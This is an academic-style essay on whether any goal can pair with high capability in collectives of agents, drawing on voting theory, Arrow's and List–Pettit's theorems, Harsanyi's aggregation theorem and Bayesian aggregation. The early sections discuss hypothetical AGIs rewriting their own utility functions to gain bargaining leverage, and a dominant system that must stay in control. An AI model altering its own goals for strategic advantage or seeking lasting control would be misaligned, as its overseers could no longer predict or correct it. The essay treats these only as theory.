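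The difficult case is a collective whose final goal is for its members to betray one another as often as possible. The betrayals would destroy the trust that lets members divide their work, and it is doubtful that acts they had all agreed to in advance would count as betrayals. A capable collective might adopt this goal, but it would not stay capable for long. Bostrom's example of an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid has the same problem, and the words "more or less" in his orthogonality thesis allow for both exceptions.

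Other goals restrict communication. A group that wants a world without electronic messages could still send millions of them while organising its campaign, if that reduced the total in the long run. An absolute rule that members must never exchange messages would limit the group more. Identical copies could still follow a plan they all remembered from before the copying, and could predict much of what the others would do. But they could not report unexpected discoveries, so they would do badly at work in which one member's next step depends on another's result. The rule therefore limits how capable any collective that follows it can be.

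This is an exception to an unqualified possibility claim, and Armstrong's restrictions do not clearly cover it. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's intelligence, while a ban on messages refers to something a collective's intelligence depends on. A single agent could have a comparable goal, such as never using its memory, but this would be very odd. Such goals are common in collectives. People may value privacy, an equal say for everyone or the freedom to leave as ends in themselves, and each of these can limit how a group organises its work. The possibility claim therefore needs a broader exception for collectives than Armstrong gives for single agents. Goals about the outside world, such as more paperclips or cleaner rivers, do not raise this difficulty.

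A goal can also be too complex for a weak system. Bostrom allows for this, and Armstrong excludes goals that would take five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to consult. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* contains a blunter objection, that the orthogonality thesis is false because some goals do not fit into a simple model of the world. For instance, an ant colony cannot aim at a fair tax system if nothing in the colony represents taxes.

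But a collective can be weak even when its members are capable. A thousand economists who could exchange only one postcard a year would achieve very little together, but each could understand a fair tax system, and they could choose their few joint actions to promote it. A collective can also divide a long goal among its members if it has some way to put the parts together, much as officials in a tax office each know a few chapters of the code. Complexity is therefore less of an obstacle for collectives than for single agents. It still prevents a collective of simple, poorly organised members from having a complex goal, but Bostrom's wording already allows for that.

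### Strong and weak orthogonality

Whether a goal is compatible with high capability may depend on the collective's environment. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes two versions of the orthogonality thesis. Weak orthogonality holds that for more or less any goal and level of intelligence, there is some environment in which an agent can have both. Strong orthogonality holds that more or less any such pair is compatible in every environment. The argument from members with a shared goal supports the weak version, which requires only one suitable environment, such as one with plenty of resources and no enemies.

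Miller and colleagues argue against the strong version. They consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad abilities, that can rewrite its own utility function and might do so to influence other agents. If two agents must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing, an agent that visibly cannot bear to receive less than $80 will probably get $80, although two such agents will get nothing. The change is worthwhile only if other agents can at least partly observe it and the AGI expects it to serve its existing goal better. Because the AGI's intelligence affects which changes it makes, its goal and intelligence no longer vary independently.

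How much an AGI would change its utility function depends on how much competition it faces. An AGI that is much more powerful than everything around it does not need to please anyone, and Miller and colleagues accept that the full orthogonality thesis applies to it. An AGI with a few powerful neighbours would probably make some changes to its utility function. An AGI in a "hyper-competitive" environment would give up almost all of its original goal.

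Miller and colleagues explain the last case with a game. Each day, every AGI is randomly paired with another, and the two can cooperate reliably only if their utility functions visibly commit them to it. Let *p* be the share of an AGI's utility function devoted to influencing other agents, with the rest left for its other goals. A higher *p* brings more resources, and an AGI that falls slightly behind its neighbours dies. Each AGI therefore has reason to raise its *p* a little above the others', so *p* moves towards 1 for all of them. Miller and colleagues compare this to perfect competition, in which firms compete away all their profits. The outcome also requires that the AGIs all have the same technology and do not agree to limit the competition. If they could enforce a cap on *p*, they would keep more of their original goals.

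The same reasoning applies to a growing alliance. In one example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser make their alliance trustworthy by adopting a common utility function that weights the two products equally. A powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because the extra thumbtacks they could all make together are worth more to them than the paperclips they would lose. The former paperclip maximiser has voluntarily changed its goal twice and now wants to abolish paperclips.

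It could have prevented this if its first change had let it accept further changes only when they also served its original goal. But its partner would then have trusted it less. The example counts against the stability claim, since the alliance loses a goal when it gains a member. It doesn't refute the possibility claim, because an alliance with no such enemy could have kept making paperclips. Firms have less need to rewrite their goals this way because courts can enforce their promises.

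### Whether goals and intelligence develop separately

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* uses "strong form" differently, to mean that making an intelligent agent with a particular goal is no harder than working out how to achieve that goal. Jessica Taylor rejects this form in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She takes it to imply that the length of an intelligent agent's program is roughly that of the part that makes it intelligent plus that of its goal. If the goal can reuse concepts the agent already needs for thinking, the program will be shorter than that. Some pairings of goal and intelligence are therefore simpler than others, and Taylor expects the simpler ones to be more common.

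Taylor also rejects the opposite view, that all goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases, but she thinks greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values. One of her arguments is that a more intelligent agent usually has a more accurate account of what exists, and the concepts in which it expressed its goal may have no exact counterpart in that account. "Paperclip" is a useful category for a being of roughly human intelligence but an unnatural one in fundamental physics, so an agent that comes to think in terms of physics has to decide what its goal now means.

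This problem might be worse for a collective than for a single agent. Copies that start with the same goal may work in different departments, learn different things and come to disagree about what counts as a paperclip. Shulman's superorganism could prevent this by replacing them with fresh copies, but it would lose what they had learned. It could also appoint one member to set the definition, which would give that member some control over the collective's goal.

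Taylor also argues that beliefs and values are hard to tell apart. Suppose one farming cooperative thinks the chance of a drought is one in three and cares equally about its harvest in dry and wet years. Another thinks the chance is one in two but cares half as much about dry years. Both give wet years twice the weight of dry years when they plan (⅔ to ⅓ for one, ½ to ¼ for the other), so they make the same choices. Taylor infers that if beliefs change with intelligence, values probably do too. She admits this is one of her weaker arguments. The example shows only that an observer may be unable to distinguish beliefs from values by behaviour, and a cooperative with written forecasts could still keep them separate.

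Taylor guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is only about three degrees, where zero would mean that they move together completely, but she says it is unclear what that number would measure. Her case is strongest against the assumption that goals stay fixed during development. She also casts some doubt on the possibility claim, because certain values may be incompatible with an accurate picture of the world. Goals that depend on a false belief, such as pleasing a god who does not exist, might be examples. But a collective could still want to please such a god after its members stopped believing in him, just as Armstrong allows an agent to have a logically impossible goal.

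Heylighen (2026) makes a more sweeping objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. No agent can consider every consequence of every action. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves a turn and 60 turns a game, has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves. Animals cope because their values direct their attention to what matters, such as food and danger, and evolution shaped their values and knowledge together. Heylighen thinks that language models have absorbed human values along with human knowledge. He expects that a model planning a paperclip factory would never propose using people as raw material. He argues that a system forced to judge everything by the number of paperclips would lose this sense of what matters and could not cope with the real world.

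Heylighen is right that a capable system needs some way to decide what is relevant, but it does not have to get this from human values. Chess programs play far better than people by selecting moves that help them win. In a paperclip collective, the steel buyers could attend to steel prices and the engineers to faults in the machines, while the final goal determined which jobs the collective paid for. Heylighen also expects intelligence to grow mainly through networks of people and AI, and says they will cooperate better if their values are well aligned. This implies that capability depends on agreement between the members, but they could agree on many different goals.

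His argument is more persuasive about where goals come from. A collective of language models trained on human writing may well start with values close to human ones, even if other goals are possible in principle.

### Selection among collectives

Competition could favour some goals over others even if every goal were equally easy to give to a collective. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* argues that an AI that wastes nothing on paperclips would eventually displace one that makes them. If one collective reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while another of the same initial size spends a little on paperclips and grows by 9%, the first will be about two and a half times as large after a century and nearly a hundred times as large after five centuries.

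A patient paperclip collective could avoid this disadvantage by making no paperclips until its rivals had gone. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that a system can seek knowledge and computing power as means to an end, and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is logically possible. But it argues that such a system would still be at a disadvantage, because it must keep translating "paperclip" into new scientific terms and resist changes that would make its motives more adaptable. The post predicts that the maximiser would lose to rivals that value intelligence for its own sake.

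That prediction depends on how large the disadvantage is, and the post gives no estimate. A large collective might need only a tiny share of its resources to keep track of what a paperclip is. One commenter also doubts that competition always rewards intelligence, because ants are successful and vast numbers of simple agents that copy themselves quickly might outcompete a few very clever ones.

Competition between groups can select for how members relate to one another as well as for what they want. Shulman expects competition to push the wages of emulations down to the cost of the computers they run on. Superorganisms with even a modest productivity advantage could then outbid more self-interested emulations for hardware. This would favour a willingness to sacrifice oneself, which is compatible with many different shared aims. But Shulman warns that if an alteration raised productivity at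 the risk of changing an emulation's values, competition might force every group to adopt it.

Competition among firms has a similar effect, since whatever its owners hope to achieve, a firm that keeps losing money will usually close. But a firm stays in business because of its conduct, and different final goals can lead to the same conduct. An owner who loves money and an owner who spends all the dividends on building cathedrals may be equally determined to cut costs. Even when competition has reduced economic profit to zero, owners still earn as much as they could elsewhere, and they can spend it on anything. Selection therefore restricts firms' conduct more than their goals. It acts on goals directly only when others can observe them and respond, as in the game with *p*.

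Selection also weakens once a collective has no serious rivals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats this as the strongest objection to its own argument, because a system with a foolish goal might need to win only once. The paper replies that staying in control would still take great intelligence, since the winner would have to watch for new threats and police its own descendants. This gives the winner a good reason to value intelligence as a means, but it might still keep its original goal.

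### From possibility to likelihood

The objections from development and selection mostly concern which collectives are likely to arise and last, so they leave weak orthogonality largely intact. Critics can reply that forecasters need to know what is likely, and that a bare possibility tells them very little. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people exaggerate the chance of hostile AI by defending the modest claim that intelligence and bad motives can go together, and then reasoning as if intelligence and motives were almost unrelated. Taylor likewise thinks that forecasters should pay more attention to the strong form of the thesis, because a correlation between intelligence and values would affect their predictions.

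The critics are right that the thesis does not predict which goals AIs will have. Armstrong himself says that the first AIs will come from a particular team with particular methods and aims, so their goals will probably cover only a small part of the possible range. He regards the thesis mainly as a warning to designers that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. The same warning applies to collectives. We cannot infer that an organisation has good aims from its power, though the thesis also gives us no reason to expect a powerful organisation to want paperclips.

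A forecast about a particular collective needs other evidence, including what its members want, how strong its rivals are and how it makes decisions. The decision procedure hardly affects the goal when all the members want the same thing, because almost any sensible rule will give them what they agree on. When members disagree, the same people can pursue different goals under different rules.

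## How voting rules produce a group's goals, and what more options do to them

Suppose the seven trustees of a charitable foundation must choose one lasting purpose from three proposals, A, B and C. Three trustees rank them A, B, C, from best to worst. Two rank them B, C, A, and the other two rank them C, B, A.

Under plurality voting, each trustee votes for one proposal and the one with the most votes wins. A gets three votes and B and C get two each, so A wins, although four of the seven trustees rank it last. Under pairwise majority voting, the trustees compare the proposals two at a time. B beats A by four votes to three and beats C by five to two, so B wins. The trustees have the same wishes, money and skills in both cases, so the voting rule alone determines whether the foundation spends the coming decades on A or on B. This gives some support to the possibility claim, because a group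 at one level of capability could have either goal.

Two rules can even rank the options in opposite orders. Gehrlein and Lepelley (2010), in *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters’ Preferences*, reproduce an example with 21 voters that Jean-Charles de Borda published in 1784. One voter ranks the candidates A, B, C, seven rank them A, C, B, seven rank them B, C, A, and six rank them C, B, A. Counting first choices puts the candidates in the order A, B, C, with eight, seven and six votes. Pairwise contests put them in the order C, B, A, because C beats both B and A, and B beats A, each time by 13 votes to 8.

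Such reversals are unusual. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) compared several voting rules on a large collection of real rankings. When one option beat every other in pairwise contests, each rule chose it in at least 88% of cases overall. The choice of rule matters most when a group's members are closely divided.

### Majorities that form a cycle

Pairwise majority voting does not always produce a winner. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates it with three voters. The first ranks the options A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. The first and third voters prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one.

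Each voter has a consistent ranking, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle. No utility function can represent the group's preferences, because it would need *U*(A) > *U*(B) > *U*(C) > *U*(A), which would make *U*(A) greater than itself. There is also no Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in pairwise contests.

The group can still reach a decision by voting in two rounds, but the order of the votes determines the result. If A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C. If B and C meet first, B wins and then loses to A. If A and C meet first, C wins and then loses to B. Whoever sets the order can make any of the three options win by saving it for the last round.

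In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. His theorem covers every rule that turns the members' rankings of more than two options into a ranking for the group. No such rule satisfies all of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
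- Weak Pareto: if every member strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if no member changes their ranking of two options, the group does not change its ranking of those two either.

Pairwise majority voting satisfies every condition except social ordering. The theorem implies that no rule can guarantee a consistent ranking for every possible membership while meeting the other four conditions. Many combinations of members' rankings still produce a consistent group ranking.

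### Contradictory judgments

Votes on judgments, like votes on preferences, can produce contradictions. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a three-judge court that must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
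|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition for liability and a majority rejects liability. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. The defendant wins if the judges vote only on liability, but loses if they vote on each condition and let those results decide liability.

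A group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these points and so opposes the plan, but each point has a majority of two to one. If they voted on each point separately and followed the results, the company would buy the guard even though none of them supports doing so.

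List and Pettit's theorem shows that no voting rule can meet three conditions and always produce group judgments that are complete (the group accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from its other judgments). The theorem applies to groups of two or more people who judge at least two independent propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation. The first condition, universal domain, requires the rule to accept every combination of rational individual judgments. Anonymity requires the group's judgments not to depend on which members hold which views. Systematicity requires the group's judgment on each proposition to depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

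The court example shows why. Let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q be "there was a breach". Exactly two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q". The three propositions have equal support, so anonymity and systematicity require the group to accept all of them or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "both P and Q", which implies P, a proposition it did not accept. The same reasoning works for any larger odd number of members. With an even number, a tie between "both" and "not both" leads to a contradiction.

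### Ways around the theorems

A group can avoid these results by giving up one of the conditions. Each method also affects whose views determine what the group pursues.

| Method | Condition given up | What settles the group's view |
|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked preferences | Unrestricted domain | The median member's preferences |
| Aligned judgments | Universal domain | The median member's judgments |
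| Dictator | Non-dictatorship or anonymity | One member |
| Premise-based voting | Systematicity | Majorities on the questions chosen as premises |
| Supermajorities | Completeness | Near-unanimous agreement, if there is any |
| Borda count | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Members' full rankings of every option |

Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that each member likes options less the further they lie from their favourite on either side. The seven trustees' preferences fit the order A, B, C. No order fits Condorcet's three voters, because each option is some voter's last choice, and the middle of three options can't be anyone's last choice. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences never produce a majority cycle, and that the median voter's favourite wins. Three trustees favour A, two favour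 B and two favour C, so the median trustee's favourite is B.

Similarly, *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that a group avoids the discursive dilemma if its members' judgments are "unidimensionally aligned", meaning the members can line up so that, on every proposition, all the supporters stand to one side of all the opponents. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the median member on every proposition, so the majority's judgments are consistent because the median member's are.

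A dictator also makes a group consistent, but usually ignores everyone else. List and Pettit describe a milder version, in which an official decides only when the members' votes conflict and the members can appeal. They compare this to a company's directors, who keep its decisions consistent but may face a shareholder revolt. Weakening social ordering, so that indifference need not carry over from one pair of options to the next, would not help much. Allan Gibbard showed that if Arrow's other conditions stay in place, every rule this allows gives power to an oligarchy, whose members get their way when they all agree and can each veto any change they oppose.

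Premise-based voting spreads power more widely, but the group must first agree on which questions are premises. One member may think the individual spending decisions should determine the total budget, while another thinks the total should determine the individual decisions. Whoever wins that argument may determine the outcome.

A supermajority rule keeps the group consistent on *k* propositions if it accepts a proposition only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members support it. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members then reject any one accepted proposition, so even if the group accepts all *k*, at least one member agrees with every one of them. Since that member is consistent, so is the group. But the group may leave many propositions undecided. With three propositions, a court of three judges would need unanimity, and the judges in the example would reach no verdict on any of them.

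The Borda count gives each option one point for every option that a member ranks below it, then adds up the points. It always produces a ranking and needs no dictator. The trustees would give B nine points and A and C six each. But the result depends on which other options are on the list, which becomes important when a group has more options.

### Adding options and questions

A group with better technology or more money usually has more projects to choose from, and the extra options can change the result of a vote even if no member changes their mind. If nobody had proposed C, its two supporters among the trustees would have voted for B, and B would have won the plurality vote by four to three. With C on the ballot, A wins. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) calls this the spoiler effect, in which removing a losing candidate changes the winner.

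The Borda count can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the trustees learn of two new projects, D and E, which are poorer versions of A. All seven prefer A to D and D to E. The three supporters of A now rank the options A, D, E, B, C, while the other four put D and E at the bottom. A now scores 20 and B scores 17, so the foundation switches from B to A, even though B still beats every other option in a pairwise vote.

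A single agent with a fixed goal may also change its choice when it gets new options, but only to one of the new options. If it preferred B to A before, it still does, so it might switch to D or E but never to A. A group that switches from B to A because D and E were added is therefore not using better means to pursue one fixed ranking of outcomes. This switch counts against the stability claim, even though the trustees' own goals have not changed.

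Pairwise majority voting avoids this problem as long as there is a Condorcet winner, but more options can make one less likely. If every ranking is equally likely for every voter and there are very many voters, there is no Condorcet winner about 9% of the time with three options, 25% with five and 49% with ten. Harrison-Trainor (2020) collects these probabilities from earlier work, including William Gehrlein's, in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*. *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* (2005) gives a proof that the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as the number of candidates grows.

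Adding members has less effect than adding options. With three options, the chance of having no Condorcet winner is 5.6% for three voters and rises only to 8.8% as the number of voters grows without limit. On these assumptions, cycles are a smaller risk for a group that becomes more capable by recruiting members than for one that does so by finding new things to do.

More questions also make judgments harder to combine. List and Pettit describe a political party that decides by majority vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then must vote in September on cuts to other spending. They use the case to show that a group's earlier decisions limit the ones it can consistently make later. Supermajority rules also become harder to use, because the threshold needed for consistency rises from just over two thirds for three connected propositions to 90% for ten and 99% for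 a hundred. A committee of fifty with a hundred connected questions would need unanimity. List and Pettit think that a group able to act only when its members largely agree would usually get nothing done.

### Control of the agenda

Many policies differ in more than one respect. A city's plan, for example, might set both the level of a tax and the share of the revenue that goes to schools. McKelvey (1976) studied majority voting over such policies in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*. According to the explanatory article *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting*, he showed that if every policy can be defeated by another, all possible policies belong to the same cycle. When policies differ in two or more respects, one is generally safe from defeat only if members' ideal policies balance one another in opposite directions around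 it. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, call such symmetry highly unlikely in large national elections.

A budget example shows how far a series of majority votes can lead a group. Suppose three departments divide 100 units of money, each cares only about its own share, and they lose whatever they do not allocate. The chair has them vote on four proposals in turn, each against the current allocation.

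| Allocation | Department 1 | Department 2 | Department 3 | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 34 | 33 | 33 | |
| First proposal | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Second proposal | 60 | 0 | 40 | 1 and 3 |
| Third proposal | 0 | 10 | 90 | 2 and 3 |
| Fourth proposal | 1 | 11 | 0 | 1 and 2 |

Every proposal passes by two votes to one, yet the departments lose 88 units and all three end up with less than they started with. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proves that such paths are normal when policies vary in several dimensions. A chain of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other, including one that every member likes less than some alternative. The proof requires only that members' utilities vary continuously and that no two members have the same preferences in any small region of the policy space.

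Someone who controlled the agenda could in principle use such a chain to impose their own goal on the group. In the budget example, this works only if the departments support whatever improves their position at the moment. A department that foresaw the fourth vote would have a reason to oppose the first. Feld, Grofman and Miller find another limit in *Limits on Agenda Control*: an agenda-setter can move a group towards the centre of its members' views much more easily than away from it. They expect most realistic agendas to end near the centre.

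Groups can also adopt procedures that prevent such chains. Shepsle's *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979) considers voting on one attribute of a policy at a time. The city council would vote on the tax rate and then on the schools' share. If members' preferences on each question are single-peaked, neither vote leads to a cycle. But the result may depend on how the council divides the policy into questions, so the people who design the procedure still have influence.

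### How often cycles occur

Cycles are unusually likely when each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking of the options. Gehrlein and Lepelley explain that about half of a large electorate then prefers A to B, about half prefers B to C, and so on. Every contest is nearly a tie, so small chance differences decide the results and can easily combine into a cycle. If voters were even slightly more likely to prefer A to each of the other options, A would almost certainly win a large election.

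Voters also influence one another. Gehrlein and Lepelley model this with an urn that starts with six balls of different colours, one for each way of ranking three options. Each voter draws a ball, adopts its ranking and returns it with another of the same colour, which makes that ranking more likely for later voters. With many voters, this influence lowers the chance of a cycle from 8.8% to 6.25%. Gehrlein and Lepelley therefore treat 8.8% as an upper bound for populations that do not specially favour either a cycle or a winner. The chance can be far higher in a population that does favour cycles. For example, three equal factions with the rankings in Condorcet's example would produce a cycle at any size.

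Cycles are rare in real elections. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, averaging about 1,730 respondents each. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings into rankings. They found no cycles in the 212 parliamentary elections. They found one in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011, but it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups. They suggest that voters' preferences are far from random because they follow a few political divisions, or even a single one.

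Ballot records show a similar pattern. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States had a Condorcet winner. One exception was probably the 2022 race for school director in Oakland, where, in head-to-head comparisons, Hutchinson beat Resnick, Resnick beat Manigo and Manigo beat Hutchinson. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* found only one earlier case among hundreds of such elections, a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis.

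Condorcet winners, options that beat every other head-to-head, are less common in other kinds of vote. According to *BallotRank*, only 73.62% of 22,309 polls on a free internet voting service had one, though some of the rest may have been ties, which are common in small groups. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, 86% of all the rankings had a Condorcet winner, and another 8% had an option that tied with at least one other but lost to none. For rankings of cities, the figures were 37% and 28%. Harrison-Trainor also mentions studies that found cycles in legislatures, including a cycle over amendments to a 1953 farm spending bill in the US House of Representatives.

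The national elections are the best evidence on how large populations vote, but they are a weak guide to how a very capable group would choose among thousands of possible projects. Parties and nominations reduce the choice to a short list before anyone votes, and many of the remaining candidates fit on a left-right line. The legislative cases are closer to what such a group would face, because members can keep proposing new versions of a policy, but they are individual examples and don't give an overall rate.

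### Whether capability leads to incoherence or central control

One could argue from these results that a more capable group has more options and more connected questions, so its votes produce more cycles and contradictions. It must then either tolerate incoherence or give someone the power to resolve them. This argument does not appear in any of the works discussed above, and the theorems it relies on contain no measure of capability. List and Pettit come closest when they say that a group can make rational judgments only by being somewhat less responsive to its members.

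The first step is unreliable because the kind of option matters as well as the number. A council choosing among a thousand tax rates is no more prone to cycles than one choosing among three, if every member has an ideal rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it. The risk of cycles comes from options that divide the members in new ways. If the council can also decide how to spend the revenue, its options vary along several dimensions instead of one, and McKelvey's results may apply.

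Some gains in capability could make cycles less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence from Christian List and others that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to single-peaked. A group that gets better at sharing and discussing information might therefore become more coherent while gaining options. List and Pettit are more cautious about whether discussion produces agreement, and cite work on how it can polarise groups.

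A group can avoid both incoherence and a dictator by using the Borda count, voting on premises or dividing a policy into separate questions. These procedures leave every member with a vote, but they give influence to whoever lists the options, selects the premises or divides the policy. An official who can only resolve contradictions would also have more to decide if contradictions became more frequent. Therefore, if a group's members remain divided while its options and questions multiply, the people who run its procedures are likely to gain influence over its goal.

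This is a problem for the stability claim but not for the possibility claim, because under weak Pareto, members who agree still pass their shared goal on to the group. Divided groups can also avoid cycles by taking account of how strongly members feel. Arrow excluded this information because he thought comparisons of utility between people were meaningless. If such comparisons are possible, a group can rank its options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Each option then has a single number, so no cycle can arise, but the group's goal depends on the weights.

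## How bargains and markets weight their members' goals

A group that ranks its options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities keeps the same goal as long as the weights stay the same. In a bargain, the weights depend on what each member could get without the others, and in a market they depend on each member's wealth. Both can change as the group becomes more capable, even if every member still wants the same things.

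### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for weighted sums is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It concerns choices between lotteries, which are options with uncertain results. The members agree on all the probabilities. Each of them maximises expected utility, and so does the group, which has a utility function *W* of its own. The group also respects unanimity, so it prefers one lottery to another if every member does, and it is indifferent if every member is. Under these assumptions *W* must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant that affects no choice:

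*W* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ.

Suppose option A gives two members utilities of 10 and 0, option B gives them 0 and 10, and option C gives each of them 5. A coin toss between A and B gives each member an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the toss and C. The group must then be indifferent too. It values the toss halfway between *W*(A) and *W*(B), so *W*(C) must also be halfway. The same reasoning applies to lotteries with other odds, and only a weighted sum of the members' utilities fits them all. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, but economists later found correct proofs.

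An option's value of *W* does not depend on the other options, so adding new ones cannot reverse the group's ranking of the old ones, as it can under the Borda count.

*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) traces a long debate about the theorem's ethical meaning and its treatment of equality, which includes a 1967 paper by Peter Diamond. Diamond's objection applies to the example above. With equal weights, the group values A as much as a coin toss between A and B, but many people would think the toss fairer because it gives both members a chance. A group that cared about fair procedures for their own sake would therefore violate Harsanyi's assumptions.

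The theorem also doesn't determine what the weights should be. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for bargains that in effect sets them. The parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains, where each party's gain is its utility under the agreement minus its utility if the talks fail.

Suppose two research teams must agree on how to divide time on a computer, and each team's utility is the square root of the time it gets. If neither team has an alternative, Nash's rule gives each of them half, which also maximizes the sum of their utilities with equal weights. If the first team could, failing agreement, get a quarter of the shared computer's total time from another supplier, it receives about 71% of the shared computer, and the weights become roughly 61:39. If the shared computer then becomes four times as large and the outside offer stays the same, the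 first team's share falls to about 60% and the weights to 55:45. The teams' aims stay the same throughout, but how much each aim counts depends on the members' opportunities outside the group and on the group's joint capability.

### Members who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result depends on shared beliefs. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) proved that, under certain technical conditions, a group whose members have different probabilities and utilities can maximise expected utility and respect unanimity only by adopting one member's preferences. With a stronger unanimity condition, even that does not work. The technical conditions exclude cases in which the members' utilities or probabilities are closely related. For example, an earlier version of the paper (1993) makes an exception for members whose utilities or probabilities are identical.

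*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) illustrates the conflict with two gentlemen who are considering a duel. Both assign a utility of 1 to winning and 0 to not fighting. The first assigns −5 to losing, while the second, who is more reckless, assigns it 0. Each is 85% sure that he would win, so the first expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from the duel, the second expects 0.85, and both want to fight.

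If the pair acts on its members' average utilities and average probabilities, a win for the first gentleman is worth 0.5, a win for the second is worth −2, and each has a 50% chance. The duel then has an expected value of −0.75, so the pair refuses a fight that both members want.

Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. The gentlemen agree to fight only because they disagree about who would win. In Dietrich's political example, all the citizens of a state want to leave a union, some because they expect leaving to open their country to the world and others because they expect it to isolate the country. A group might reasonably ignore its members' unanimous preference in such cases, but it then needs another way to combine their beliefs.

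Simple averaging goes wrong when the group learns something. In Dietrich's story, the second gentleman would win if he were stronger or had a superior weapon. The first gentleman puts the chances of these at 5% and 10%, and the second puts them at 15% and 70%. They then discover that neither has a superior weapon. A single person who began with the pair's average probabilities would now give the first gentleman an 83% chance of winning and would favour the duel, with an expected value of 0.08. The gentlemen's own updated probabilities that the first will win are 94% and 50%, which average 72%, so the pair values the duel at −0.19 and still refuses it. An observer who assumed that the pair learned as one person does might wrongly conclude that its goal had changed.

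Dietrich proves that a group can avoid this problem only by taking an ordinary average of its members' utilities and a geometric average of their probabilities. To average two members' beliefs geometrically with equal weights, the group multiplies the two probabilities of each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The theorem requires the group to respect unanimity only when its members share all their beliefs. A group with this rule has a fixed utility function and learns exactly as one rational person would. New information therefore changes its choices without changing its goal, as the stability claim requires.

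However, the geometric rule also overrides the gentlemen's wishes, because it gives the duel a value of −0.74 even before they learn about the weapon, when they all want to fight. People who are free to walk away may refuse to join a group that rejects what they all want, which raises the question of what arrangement they would accept.

### Contracts that settle bets

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) study parties who set up an agent, such as a robot or a company, to act for them and agree in advance on the policy it will follow. The parties want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for another. Each party judges the policies by its own beliefs.

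Call the parties Alice and Bob. They could choose between policies by lottery, so the pairs of expected utilities open to them form a convex shape, and every point on its Pareto-optimal edge maximises some weighted sum. A Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises

*w*_A E_A[*U*_A] + *w*_B E_B[*U*_B],

where E_A is an expectation based on Alice's probabilities and E_B one based on Bob's. Suppose the agent will make one observation *o* before it acts. Alice's expected utility is then the sum, over all possible observations, of the probability she gives to each one multiplied by the utility she would expect after it. The same is true of Bob, so the agent is maximising

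Σ_o ( *w*_A P_A(*o*) E_A[*U*_A | *o*] + *w*_B P_B(*o*) E_B[*U*_B | *o*] ).

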